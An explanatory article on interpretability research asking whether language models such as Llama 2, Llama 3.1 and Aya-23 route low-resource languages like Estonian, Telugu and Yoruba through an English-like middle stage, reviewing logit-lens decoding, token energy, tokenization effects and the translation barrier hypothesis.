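# Do language models process low-resource languages through English? Evidence from decoding their middle layers

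## How a model's middle layers are decoded into words

Large language models can read and write dozens of languages, even when nearly all of their training text is English. Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, can handle German and Chinese, although its training text was 89.7% English, 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese. One proposed explanation is that such a model converts other languages into something close to English in its middle layers, does most of its processing there, and converts the result back at the end. English would then be a pivot language, which the model passes through even when neither the input nor the output is in English. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) looked for this pivot in *Do Llamas Work in English?* by turning Llama 2's intermediate computations into words. When the prompts were in French, German, Russian or Chinese, those words were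 mostly English.

It is less clear whether models also process languages with very little training text, such as Estonian, Telugu or Yoruba, through English. If a model routes Yoruba through English, English vocabulary and metaphor may leak into its Yoruba. If it doesn't, its ability to handle Yoruba needs another explanation. The evidence comes from probes, which read information out of a model's internal vectors, but no probe shows a language directly. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, treat a model's "latent language" as something researchers can only estimate. The details of the estimate matter a lot because several work differently for Estonian than for French.

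### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before the model computes anything, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a character or a single byte. Llama 2 has 32,000 of them. The model looks up a vector for each token (a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama 2) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, 32 in that model. At token position i, layer j computes an update from the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, and adds it to what was already there:

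h_i^(j) = h_i^(j−1) + f_j(h_1^(j−1), …, h_i^(j−1))

A hidden state is the vector h that the model computes for one token position after a given layer. Each layer only adds to this vector, so it has the same number of dimensions after layer 15 as after layer 32.

After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so the product is one score per token. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives the probability that each token comes next.

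### The logit lens

The logit lens applies those last steps early. It takes a hidden state h from a middle layer and treats it as though it were the final one:

p = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here p gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and norm is the model's own final normalisation. The technique comes from a 2020 post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist. It needs no training, but it does need the model's weights, so the evidence comes from open models such as Llama and Aya. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (Bafna, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula above, while *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the normalisation.

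Wendler and colleagues illustrate the result by prompting the smallest Llama 2 to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese. The final layer gives the correct "花", but several layers earlier the lens gives "flower".

This method isn't guaranteed to work, because training fits W_U only to the last hidden state, and a middle layer could store the same information in a form that W_U turns into nonsense. It works as well as it does because each layer adds a modest change to a running sum, so later hidden states tend to resemble the final one. Early hidden states often don't, and in the first half of Llama 2's layers, Wendler and colleagues found a distribution close to uniform over the whole vocabulary. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) restricts its analysis to the last ten layers for this reason. A tuned lens is meant to correct the mismatch with a learned adjustment for each layer, but it has a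 drawback that matters for this question.

The lens also misses some of what the hidden state contains. It scores each token by the dot product of the hidden state with that token's row of W_U, so any part of the hidden state at right angles to all the relevant rows doesn't affect the scores, though later layers may still use it. When the lens ranks an English token first, the hidden state has a larger dot product with that token's row than with any other token's row, but this doesn't establish that the model has stored an English word.

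### From a token to a language

The formula yields tokens, which must then be identified by language. This is often impossible because the same token can belong to several languages. For example, "an" is a word in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues avoided this problem by using prompts with one obvious correct answer. They showed the model a few words with their translations, then a new word without a translation, and measured only the probability of the correct answer in each language of interest.

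If the answer is a single token in every language, this amounts to reading off one number per language. Usually it isn't, so they sum the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the correct word w in language ℓ:

P(ℓ) = Σ p(t), over all tokens t in Start(w)

The first-token probability of a word w is the total probability of the tokens in Start(w), the set of tokens that can begin w. For "flower", the set contains "f", "fl", "flow" and "flower", with and without a leading space. For "花", it contains the character and the token for the first of its three bytes. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, widen the set to cover synonyms, so that "magasin" and "boutique" both count as French for "shop".

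The probabilities of the answer's first token in different languages usually add up to well under one. To get a distribution over languages, Bayazit and colleagues divide each probability by the total over the candidate languages. This is reasonable, but it can hide how little probability the layer assigns to the answer in any of them. In an invented example, a middle layer assigns 0.020 to the English word, 0.005 to the Estonian word, and the remaining 0.975 to unrelated tokens. Normalised over the two languages, the layer is 0.020 / 0.025 = 80% English and 20% Estonian. A layer that assigns 0.64 to the English word and 0.16 to the Estonian one gets the same percentages.

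English's normalised share also depends on which languages are candidates. Adding Finnish to the invented case with a probability of 0.015 lowers English's share to 50%, although nothing in the model has changed. Bayazit and colleagues plot the raw sums in their probability curves but use the normalised version for summary statistics, so readers have to check which one a given claim uses. Trinley and colleagues apply a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches. On a plain reading, neither word in the invented case would pass it.

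For longer answers, Bafna and colleagues let the model generate its answer normally, one token at a time, and apply the lens at every step. Joining a middle layer's top token from each step gives that layer's version of the whole word. However, each step after the first has the final layer's earlier tokens in its context. In a translation of "animal" from Hindi to Turkish, one middle-layer output was "동물lar", the Korean word for animal with a Turkish plural ending. The ending may well come from the Turkish tokens that the model had already produced.

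Bafna and colleagues then look the string up in lists of translations, and pass anything they don't find to an automatic language classifier. In a manual check on two language pairs, the classifier was right for 80% of the middle-layer outputs. From the translation matches they compute the share of items for which at least one middle layer decodes to the correct meaning in any language, which can be called intermediate accuracy. The lists hold an average of 12.9 acceptable words per concept for Russian and 7.5 for English, but 1.4 for Yoruba and only one for Telugu and Amharic. The measure would therefore miss a correct but less common Telugu word even when it would count the Russian equivalent.

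### False matches

The most obvious source of error is words that start alike in two languages. English "photograph" and French "photographier" both begin with the token "photo", so probability on that token counts for both languages. Wendler and colleagues exclude such pairs, and Dumas and colleagues ensure that no two word sets they compare share a token, but Bayazit and colleagues keep words that share a beginning with English. Estonian has many international words that resemble English ones, such as "telefon" and "telephone", and each one in a test set can make Estonian look like English or the reverse.

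Loanwords can make it hard to identify the language of a decoded word, even when the input is in a different script. One of the Telugu inputs used by Bafna and colleagues, "క్లిఫ్", is the English word "cliff" in Telugu letters. When the model translated it into Italian, a layer near the end decoded to "clic", which the classifier labelled English. "Clic" looks more like a copy of the input's sound than an English word for the concept.

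Chinese and Japanese are similarly hard to tell apart because they share characters. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) measures only whether hidden states lean towards English or non-English tokens, and relies on manual inspection to judge which tokens are Japanese. Scripts that the tokenizer breaks into bytes are even harder to distinguish. In UTF-8, the standard text encoding, every Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Thai letter starts with the same byte, so a match on that byte can't identify which of the five languages it is.

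### What "low-resource" means, and why it changes the measurement

A low-resource language is one with little text in a particular model's training data. The same language can be low-resource for one model and not for another, and the number of speakers doesn't determine which. The absolute amount of text matters as well as the percentage. Chinese makes up only 0.13% of Llama 2's training text, but that is 2.6 billion tokens. Developers rarely publish the full breakdown by language, so researchers often rely on supported languages, the ones that the developers say they trained the model to handle. Aya-23, a multilingual model from the company Cohere, supports 23 languages, and Meta's Llama 3.1 supports eight. Of these two models, only Aya-23 supports Indonesian, only Llama 3.1 supports Thai, and neither supports Estonian, Telugu or Yoruba. Support is a rough guide to how much training text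 a language has. Bafna and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 behaves on Indonesian much as it does on a supported language, presumably because its training data contains a fair amount of Indonesian.

Developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary by merging character sequences that occur often in a sample of text. *The Token Tax* (2025) notes that languages that are rare in the sample get fewer merges, so their words are split into more tokens. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) measured this for GPT-5's tokenizer on parallel text: 1.22 tokens per word for English, 1.87 for Swahili, 2.26 for Yoruba and 8.97 for Amharic, which has its own script.

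Scarce training text is only one reason some languages need more tokens per word. Languages that build long words out of many parts need more regardless. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) reports 2.7 to 3.0 tokens per word for the Baltic and Uralic languages (the latter include Estonian), against 1.2 to 1.7 for English and the Romance languages. A design flaw can also raise the count. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) shows that a widely used rule for cutting text into words before merging begins also cuts at every vowel sign in scripts such as Devanagari. Two tokenizers that differed only in this rule produced 4.78 tokens per Nepali word with it and 1.58 without it. Raising the Nepali share of the training text from 5% to 95% barely changed the count for the tokenizer with the rule.

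Tokenization matters for the lens because the lens decodes single tokens. In Llama 2, all of the Chinese test words that Wendler and colleagues used are single tokens, as are 55% of the French words, 13% of the Russian words and one of the 99 Estonian words. So the English answer has its own token, with a row in W_U that training has tied to its meaning, while the Estonian answer has only an opening fragment that it shares with many unrelated words. A hidden state that carried the concept in no particular language could still be closer to the English token, because English has a token for the whole word. Wendler and colleagues noticed that the detour through English looked less pronounced in languages with whole-word tokens. This effect would make English appear more often in low-resource results, but it is hard to say by how much.

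### The lens reads the output side

The model uses the hidden state at the last position of a prompt to predict the next token, so the lens at that position shows candidates for the answer rather than the words of the question. When Llama 2 translates from French into Chinese, the French word never appears among these candidates. Wendler and colleagues left input-language words out of their translation plots because those words had zero probability in every layer.

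"The model processes Estonian through English" could mean that Estonian input becomes English-like as the model reads it, or that the model forms English-like answers and then turns them into Estonian. Translating from Chinese into Estonian gives evidence about the second. To learn about the first, researchers have to vary the input language while keeping the output language fixed, and see whether the decoded words change. They cannot separate the two with tasks in which the model repeats a word or fills a gap within one language.

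Trinley and colleagues compared the effects of input and output languages across 54 translation tasks. Using a language as the output significantly affected the decoded probabilities for 12 of 13 languages, while using it as the input did so for only 7. Bafna and colleagues paired three input languages (Spanish, Hindi and Telugu) with the same 36 output languages. This design suits the question, but they always wrote the instruction in English, so some of the English in the middle layers might come from the prompt.

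Even when read carefully, the lens provides only correlational evidence. It shows what a hidden state resembles, but later layers may not use that resemblance. Activation patching tests whether later layers use the information in a hidden state. It runs the model on two prompts and replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from the other. If the output changes, for instance from Chinese to Italian, the hidden state carried information about the output language that later layers used.

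### Four positions and their predictions

If there is an English-like stage, as the first position holds, the correct English word should gain probability in the middle layers whatever the input and output languages are, and the output-language word should overtake it only near the end. This pattern should be at least as strong for low-resource languages as for French. Wendler and colleagues hold a weaker version, in which the middle layers work with concepts that are merely closer to English than to other languages. The two versions can't be distinguished with the lens alone, because both predict that the English word "flower" will rank first.

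Bafna and colleagues argue for a second view, that the middle layers draw on a mixture of well-supported languages, with English as the largest part. If so, decoding the middle layers should produce the correct words in several languages. The mixture should follow the model's training data, with less English in Aya-23 than in Llama 3.1, and should stay much the same whatever the output language. Estonian or Yoruba words should be rare until the last few layers, because the model would first work in languages it knows well.

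On the third account, the intermediate form is Latin script, and English is only its most frequent case. Before Hindi output, the lens should show Hindi words spelled in Latin letters, such as "pani" for "पानी" (water), as well as English words. Counting Latin-script tokens can't distinguish this account from an English-like stage, because English is also written in Latin script. The evidence in *The Latin Substrate* that does distinguish them is romanised fragments of words. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) sums the probability of all Latin-script tokens and, separately, of English function words such as "the", and finds that both begin to rise around layer 16, well before Cyrillic or Chinese characters do at layer 24. An English-like stage would produce the same pattern. The two accounts are especially hard to separate for Estonian, which already uses the Latin alphabet.

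The fourth position is that some inputs reach no shared stage. If a model barely understands Telugu, its middle layers would hold no concept to decode, and the lens should show no correct word in any language, even when the output language is an easy one such as French. Only experiments that vary the input can test this prediction. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) gives it some initial plausibility by comparing hidden states directly and finding that those for Telugu and Swahili are less similar to those for English than the hidden states for high-resource languages are. If the lens shows no correct word, the result is harder to interpret than a word in an unexpected language, because the meaning may be present in a part of the hidden state that W_U does not pick up.

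## The case for an English-like stage

A model that has learned most of what it knows from English would have much less to learn if it reused that knowledge for other languages, because it would only need to map each language to and from an English-like stage. The benefit should be largest for a language such as Estonian, which has far too little text to teach a model much about the world. Wendler and colleagues list several projects in which developers had already got better results by first translating prompts into English. They also quote a 2023 news report from Estonia, which said that the machine "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". As far as they knew, nobody had tested the idea inside a model.

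### Three tasks in Llama 2

The experiments used Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers respectively. The models did three tasks. In the translation task, each prompt included four example pairs. The repetition task had the same layout but with the same word on both sides, so the model only had to copy. In the cloze task, the model filled a gap in a sentence, such as one about an object people use to play soccer and basketball. GPT-4 wrote these sentences in English, and the translation service DeepL put them into the other languages.

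Wendler and colleagues started with 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations. They translated these into German, French and Russian and dropped any translations that began like the English word, which left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. The Chinese results are their cleanest evidence, because guaranteeing a single token for each English word gives English an advantage over Russian but not over Chinese.

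When the model translated into Chinese or filled a gap in a Chinese sentence, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability rose steeply around the middle, then fell while the Chinese word's slowly increased, overtook it and rose sharply in the last five layers. The pattern was the same in all three model sizes, for German, French and Russian, and for Chinese in Mistral-7B, a model from another developer. The only exception among these languages was the Chinese repetition task, where the Chinese word's probability rose together with the English word's or ahead of it.

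They also plotted each prompt's path through the 70B model on a two-dimensional map, which places a hidden state near the tokens to which the lens assigns high probability. In translations from German to Chinese, the paths passed through a cluster of English words before reaching a cluster of Chinese ones. These clusters contain the answers to all the prompts, so the middle layers seem to raise the probability of English words in general as well as that of the one correct English word.

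### Token energy

The lens turns any hidden state into probabilities, however little of that hidden state has to do with words. To estimate how much does, Wendler and colleagues defined a quantity called token energy. Let u_t be the row of the unembedding matrix for token t, and v the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The token energy E of a hidden state h is then:

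E(h)² = [ (1/v) · Σ_t cos²(h, u_t) ] / [ (1/v²) · Σ_s Σ_t cos²(u_s, u_t) ]

The numerator is the average squared cosine between the hidden state and the tokens, and the denominator is the average squared cosine between pairs of tokens. If E is 1, or 100%, the hidden state is as close to the vocabulary as a typical token is. If E is 0, the hidden state is at right angles to every token, so the lens gives them all the same score.

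An invented model with three dimensions and two tokens shows how this works. The tokens point along (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the hidden state is (0.2, 0, 0.98). Its cosines with the two tokens are 0.2 and 0, so the numerator is 0.02. The denominator is 0.5, because each token has a cosine of 1 with itself and 0 with the other. E² is therefore 0.04, and E is 0.2. The lens ranks the first token on top, although 96% of the hidden state's squared length lies along the third axis, where neither token has any component. (In Llama 2 the tokens span every dimension, so the separation is a matter of degree.)

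An energy of about 0.2 is also what Wendler and colleagues found in most layers of the 70B model when it translated into Chinese. They combined it with entropy, which measures how widely the lens spreads its probability. Fourteen bits of entropy correspond to an even spread over about 16,000 tokens, and two bits to an even spread over four. Together with the language probabilities, the two measures divide the 80 layers into three phases:

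| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

The lens assigns high probabilities to its top tokens in layers 41–70, even though the hidden state is mostly orthogonal to the tokens' vectors, because hidden states are long vectors. After normalisation they have a length of about 90, and the tokens' vectors have a length of about 1.5. A token with a cosine of only 0.1 to the hidden state therefore scores about 90 × 1.5 × 0.1 = 13.5. If the other 31,999 tokens all scored zero, softmax would give this one about 96% of the probability. So a small English component is enough to make the lens output look overwhelmingly English.

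### Translation into English, or concepts near English

On the strong reading of these results, the model literally translates its input into English and then translates its answer back. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) state this view most plainly in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* They decoded every layer of Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B and sorted the resulting tokens into English and non-English. When the questions were not in English, the tokens were mostly non-English in the early layers, mostly English in the middle and mostly non-English again at the end. The researchers proposed that the model converts the question into English, reasons in English and then answers in the language of the question. In their account, the attention components do the reasoning, while the feed-forward components supply knowledge from many languages.

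To test this, they looked for language-specific neurons. A neuron here is one row or column of a parameter matrix, and it counts as specific to French if switching it off noticeably changes a layer's output for every document in a French sample. Switching off language-specific neurons, about 0.13% of all neurons, cut Vicuna's average summarisation score in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian from 26.6 to 0.37, while switching off as many random neurons left it at 26.7. Switching off only the language-specific neurons in the early layers reduced reading comprehension by 14% in the other languages but not in English. The attention components also had fewer language-specific neurons in the middle layers than elsewhere.

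These experiments are good evidence that the early and late layers do language-specific work and that the middle layers do less of it. They are weaker evidence that the middle layers work in English, because language-neutral middle layers would also have few neurons specific to French or Chinese. Zhao and colleagues describe the first stage both as a conversion into English and as a conversion into a "unified representation", and the neuron experiments are compatible with either description.

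Wendler and colleagues connect their weaker reading to the three phases. The first phase assembles tokens into words and larger units of meaning. The second phase works in a "concept space", where a hidden state represents a concept such as sweetness along with other information, such as the context and the language the answer should be in. They say these concepts are close to English words because the model was trained on so much English. The third phase keeps only the information needed to pick a word in the output language.

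They illustrate this with a globe. Words lie along the equator, with English on the left and Chinese on the right, and their front-to-back position gives their meaning. A hidden state starts at the north pole, at right angles to every word. It moves down towards the correct meaning and then along the equator into the Chinese half. On the way it passes closer to the English word than to the Chinese one, but it never stops at the English word.

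The energy figures favour this account. If layer 55 held the word "flower" the way the last layer holds an output word, token energy should rise around layer 41, where English becomes more probable than Chinese. It stays flat for another 30 layers and rises only when Chinese becomes the more probable language. A defender of the strong reading could reply that the model stores an English word in the middle layers along with a lot of other information, which would also keep the energy low. Token energy can't settle this, because it measures how much of a hidden state points away from the vocabulary, not what that part contains. Wendler and colleagues concede that they know little about how the concept space is structured.

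A sharper test would use distinctions that English words don't make. Russian has separate basic words for light blue ("голубой") and dark blue ("синий"). A model that translated both into the English word "blue" would lose the difference, while a model that represented them with a concept close to "blue" could keep it. The test would matter more for low-resource languages, because literal translation would erase such distinctions from their output, whereas an English-leaning concept space might only blur them.

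### The Estonian test

Wendler and colleagues examined only one low-resource language, Estonian, in an appendix and only with the 7B model. According to the published breakdown of Llama 2's training text, Estonian makes up less than 0.005% of it, compared with 0.03% for Finnish, a related language.

When the model translated into Estonian, the English word appeared first and the Estonian word became more probable only in the final layers, as with French or Chinese. The correct Estonian word ended with a much lower probability than correct words in the other languages. These results are expected if the model has an English-like stage, and they are the best direct evidence for one in a low-resource language. However, they concern only the model's output, because Estonian was the language of the answer.

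On the cloze task, which required understanding an Estonian sentence, the model scored 0% after the last layer. The Estonian answers had slightly more than zero probability in the middle layers, where the lens decoded to English. If those English words were the right answers, the model had understood some of the sentences and failed only to produce the Estonian word. Wendler and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. They suspect that the task was too hard, and suggest that accepting synonyms or having people write the sentences might have raised the score.

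That leaves repetition as the only task with Estonian input that the model could do, and here the Estonian word overtook the English one in the middle layers. This is awkward for the idea that whole-word tokens shorten the detour through English, with which Wendler and colleagues explain the Chinese exception. They add that missing tokens force the model through an English-biased space. If so, Estonian should show the longest detour of all. Their results for repetition are instead:

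| Language | Test words | Single-token words | Order on the repetition task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 139 | 139 (100%) | Chinese with or before English |
| French | 56 | 31 (55%) | English first |
| German | 104 | 45 (43%) | English first |
| Russian | 115 | 15 (13%) | English first |
| Estonian | 99 | 1 (1%) | Estonian overtakes English in the middle layers |

The two languages that depart from the English-first order are those with the most and the fewest single-token words. So the availability of whole-word tokens can't be the only cause, though tokenization may still matter.

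First-token probability could also make the Estonian score too high. The Estonian for "book" is "raamat", so any probability on "r" or "ra" counts as Estonian, even if the layer is predicting a different word. Wendler and colleagues don't mention excluding Estonian words that begin like their English counterparts, but a shared beginning can't explain the result, because it raises both scores equally.

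Fragments that Estonian words share with unrelated words could raise the Estonian score alone. Chance would contribute very little, because if probability were spread evenly over all 32,000 fragments, ten of them would receive about 0.03%. The fragments could raise the score much only if the middle layers favoured them. The layers evidently didn't on the translation task, where the scoring was the same and Estonian stayed below English until the final layers.

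Repetition does offer a reason, because the prompt contains the word that the model has to produce. The model can copy the opening fragment of "raamat" without recognising the word, and the lens would count that fragment as Estonian. But Llama 2 could copy fragments of Russian words in the same way, and English still came first for Russian. Perhaps the model recognises the Russian words as well as copying them, so that an English-leaning concept appears alongside the copy, while it only copies many of the Estonian words. The repetition result would then reflect a failure to understand the input, rather than an Estonian-language stage or a shorter detour. Splitting the 99 words by whether the model can translate them into English would test this explanation, which predicts that English should come first for the words it can translate.

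Evidence from another method suggests that splitting words into fragments does not in itself keep a language from reaching a shared stage. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) breaks models' computations into small components and traces which ones contribute to a prediction. Languages whose words were split into more pieces had weaker connections from their tokens to the relevant components (a correlation of −0.82), because the early layers first had to put the words back together. Arabic words were heavily split, but Arabic still reached the same shared components in the middle layers as the other languages. The suggestion about missing tokens is a separate matter, because it concerns how a model writes a language rather than how it reads one.

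### The semantic hub hypothesis

Single words in rigid prompts are a narrow basis for a claim about how models process language. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested ordinary text and extended the finding into a broader theory. The name comes from neuroscience, where some researchers believe that a hub in the human brain combines meaning from vision, hearing and other sources. Under their hypothesis, inputs with the same meaning should have similar hidden states in the middle layers, whatever their language or medium. When one language dominates the training data, these hidden states should also lie close to words in that language.

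For the first part, they compared the hidden states within each of 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences. They subtracted the average similarity of sentences that don't match, since hidden states can resemble each other for reasons unrelated to meaning. They tested Llama 2, Llama 3, the mainly Chinese model Baichuan-2 and BLOOM, which has a fairly balanced mix of languages. In all four, translations were more similar than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers.

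For the second part, they gave Llama 3 the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia passages and used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of the next Chinese word and its English translation. The English word had the higher probability from layer 17 to layer 31 of the model's 32 layers. The English-first pattern therefore doesn't depend on the word lists and example pairs used in the original experiments. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) reports similar decoding results for French, German, Dutch and Mandarin in newer models.

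Wu and colleagues also estimated the overall language of each layer without relying on a correct answer. They assigned each decoded token to languages according to how often it appears in each language's web text. In the Llama models, English dominated the middle layers even when the text was Chinese. The middle layers of Baichuan-2 were closer to Chinese, even for English text. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that Chinese dominated in a version of Llama adapted to Chinese. The evidence therefore supports a stage that resembles a model's main training language, which is English for most models.

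The lens didn't decode BLOOM's middle layers into any clear language. Its top-ranked tokens were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning, although translations still had similar hidden states. So a model can have a stage shared across languages that the lens doesn't decode into any language.

The hypothesis also covers arithmetic, computer code, images and sound. When an image model processed plain patches of colour, the token closest to the hidden state in some middle layers was the colour's English name more than 20% of the time. Such results fit the concept account better than the strong reading, because a patch of colour has no words to translate. It is easier to explain why the hidden state for a red patch is close to "red" if the middle layers represent the colour itself in a region near English words.

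Wu and colleagues tested whether the models use the shared representation by changing it. They took the difference between Llama's hidden states for "Good" and "Bad" at layer 17, multiplied it by five, and added it to the hidden states at the start of a Spanish or Chinese text. They then measured how positive the model's continuation of the text was. For comparison, they did the same with the Spanish and Chinese words for good and bad.

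The English words worked about as well as the words in the text's own language, and sometimes better. In Llama 2, the average sentiment score of the Spanish continuations was 0.144 without any change. Trying to lower it with the Spanish words left it at 0.143, while using the English words lowered it to 0.097. The text remained about as fluent and relevant. The researchers used hidden states rather than the tokens' own vectors because the vectors for "good" and "bueno" might already be related for reasons unrelated to the middle layers.

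In a more precise experiment, researchers took sums such as 4 = 1 + 3 and shifted the model's hidden state after the plus sign from "three" towards "two", using the difference between the representations of English number words. When the shift was strong enough, the model wrote 2 and then added the missing 1 in more than 90% of cases, giving 4 = 1 + 2 + 1. Later layers had evidently used the altered number, since the model adjusted the rest of the sum to fit.

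These interventions are the strongest part of the case because they show that the shared representation affects the model's output, but they don't establish that the representation is English. If "good" and "bueno" activate the same language-neutral direction, the English words should steer Spanish text as they did. Sentiment is also a broad property, and a model could share a direction for good and bad across languages without sharing one for "spoon" or "flower".

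### From well-resourced to low-resource languages

The idea of an English-like stage comes from experiments by Wendler and colleagues, which Wu and colleagues extended. Besides English, the two groups tested Chinese, German, French, Russian, Spanish and Estonian. Their only evidence on low-resource languages is from 99 Estonian words, which Wendler and colleagues tested in the smallest Llama 2 with mixed results. Zhao and colleagues used only high-resource languages in their neuron experiments, because the models already handled them well. They also improved performance in low-resource languages by 2.3% on average by fine-tuning language-specific neurons on a few hundred documents, but this improvement isn't evidence of which language the middle layers resemble.

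*Language Defaults Before Content*, a later paper, adds one suggestive case, Nynorsk, the less common of Norwegian's two written standards. When a model went from English to Nynorsk, the combined probability of English function words rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. An English-like stage would produce this rise and fall. But some of those words may have come from the English input, and the model can also draw on the much larger amount of text in Nynorsk's close relatives.

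Evidence from mathematical reasoning is harder to use. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* applied the logit lens to maths problems in many languages and found that the correct answer's rank improves across layers in a similar way in all of them. The paper infers that the models follow much the same internal steps in every language. Since the answers are numbers, their ranks can't show whether those steps are closer to English or to anything else.

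To extend the case to low-resource languages, its defenders have to rely on the argument that the less text a language has, the more a model should gain by reusing what it learned from English. But the model also needs text in that language to learn how to map it into the shared stage. Scarce text could therefore make the shared stage more useful while also preventing the model from learning to use it.

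*MEXA* (2024) gives some reason to doubt that models convert low-resource languages well into English-like representations. Its method assumes that models pivot through English, and measures how well their hidden states for sentences in other languages align with those for the English translations. Across nine models, this alignment had an average correlation of 0.90 with performance on multilingual tests, as one would expect if models did better in languages that let them use more of their English knowledge. A map of Llama 3.1's hidden states at layer 13 shows most languages mixed together, while the very low-resource languages form their own clusters. Maps of this kind can exaggerate the gaps between groups, but these languages also have the lowest alignment scores, which don't depend on the map.

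## The case for a mixture of well-supported languages

When Wendler and colleagues followed translations through Llama 2, they plotted only the probabilities of the English word and the word in the output language. If a middle layer also favoured the word in a third language, such as Portuguese or Korean, the plots would not have shown it. The English-first pattern therefore doesn't establish that English is the only language in the middle layers. On the mixture view, other languages that the model learned well should appear there too, in a mix that reflects the training data.

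Bafna and colleagues tested this by comparing middle-layer outputs with word lists in 36 languages. They wanted to explain why models write poorly in low-resource languages. They suspected that a model first finds the meaning it has to express, in much the same way whatever the output language, and then puts that meaning into the output language in its last few layers. Their "translation barrier hypothesis" is that the second step causes a large share of the failures.

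### 400 concepts and 108 language pairs

The researchers asked ChatGPT for lists of English nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, removed proper nouns and culturally specific terms, and sampled 100 words of each type. They used Google Translate to translate these 400 words, including synonyms, into the other 35 languages. One Turkish speaker and one Polish speaker rated samples of the lists for plausibility and coverage on a scale from 1 to 4, and the averages were between 3.4 and 3.9. The Turkish and Polish lists have about ten words per concept, so these ratings are weak evidence about languages whose lists have only one or two.

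The models were Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with eight billion parameters. The English instructions asked for a single word and included no worked examples. Of the three input languages, both models support Spanish and Hindi, but neither supports Telugu. The 36 output languages included every language that at least one of the models supports, plus 11 that neither does, among them Marathi, Nepali, Swahili, Yoruba and Amharic.

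Bafna and colleagues decoded the last ten layers of each model. In preliminary runs, correct words began to appear about ten layers from the end, and including earlier layers gave similar results.

### Intermediate accuracy and translation loss

For intermediate accuracy, any layer before the last can supply the correct word, in any language except the input language. The final accuracy is the share of items for which the last layer gives an accepted word in the output language. The translation loss proportion (TLP) combines the two to estimate how much of the total failure comes from the second step:

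TLP = (items correct in some middle layer − items correct at the end) / (items wrong at the end)

Suppose that a model translates 400 Spanish words into Marathi. For 320 of them, some middle layer decodes to a correct word in some language, but the final answer is correct for only 80 words, all among those 320. The model therefore fails on 320 of the 400 words. In 320 − 80 = 240 of these failures, it had the meaning but failed to express it in Marathi, so the TLP is 240 / 320 = 75%. In the other 80 failures, no layer produced a correct word in any language.

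A model can have a low TLP and still translate badly, because the TLP also falls when the middle layers don't reach the right meaning. When Aya translated from Telugu into Cebuano, no middle layer gave a correct word for 74% of the inputs. For nearly all of the other 26%, a middle layer gave a correct word but the final Cebuano output was wrong. The TLP was therefore only about a quarter, even though almost every answer was wrong.

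### The languages in the middle layers

When the output language was French or Indonesian, the middle layers first decoded to correct words in other languages, and correct French or Indonesian words replaced them near the end. For Marathi, the correct words in other languages also disappeared, but few correct Marathi words replaced them. The change began around the fourth-last layer, slightly earlier in Aya than in Llama. For English, correct English words appeared early and stayed.

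To identify the languages used in the first step, Bafna and colleagues counted the correct words in the layers before this change, leaving out words in the output language. English was the most common language in both models but accounted for only 30.7% of the correct words in Aya and 48.5% in Llama. Most of the rest were in other supported or high-resource languages, with small shares in many low-resource ones. The 15 most common languages covered 85% of the correct words in Aya and 97% in Llama.

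Some of the decoded words came from languages with no obvious connection to the task. When the model translated Spanish words into Uzbek, one layer decoded to the Vietnamese "chậm" for "lento" (slow), and a layer decoded to a Persian word for "piso" (floor). A few whole-sentence examples mixed languages within one output. For a sentence translated from French to Chinese, one layer decoded to a mix of Chinese words, the English "already" and "nervous", and the Indonesian "cukup" (enough).

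The percentages describe a collection of decoded words, and each layer contributes at most one word per item. The percentages could be mixed because single hidden states are close to several languages at once, or because some concepts are decoded as English words and others as Vietnamese words. In the second case, a model would have a pivot language for each concept, perhaps depending on which word it learned best. Researchers would have to look at the runner-up tokens in each layer, as well as the top token, to tell the two cases apart.

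The mixture view predicts the lower share of English in Aya, since Aya's training was more multilingual. But the languages in the middle layers do not appear in proportion to the training data. Trinley and colleagues put the multilingual part of Llama 3.1's training text at about 8%, yet more than half of the correct words decoded from its middle layers were not English.

The word lists explain some of this gap. The average list lengths add up to about 209 accepted words per concept across the 36 languages, of which 7.5 are English. If the middle layers produced accepted words at random, less than 4% would be English. The actual share in Llama is far above that, but far below the English share of the training text. So the middle layers do favor English, but the size of its lead depends partly on how many accepted words the other languages have.

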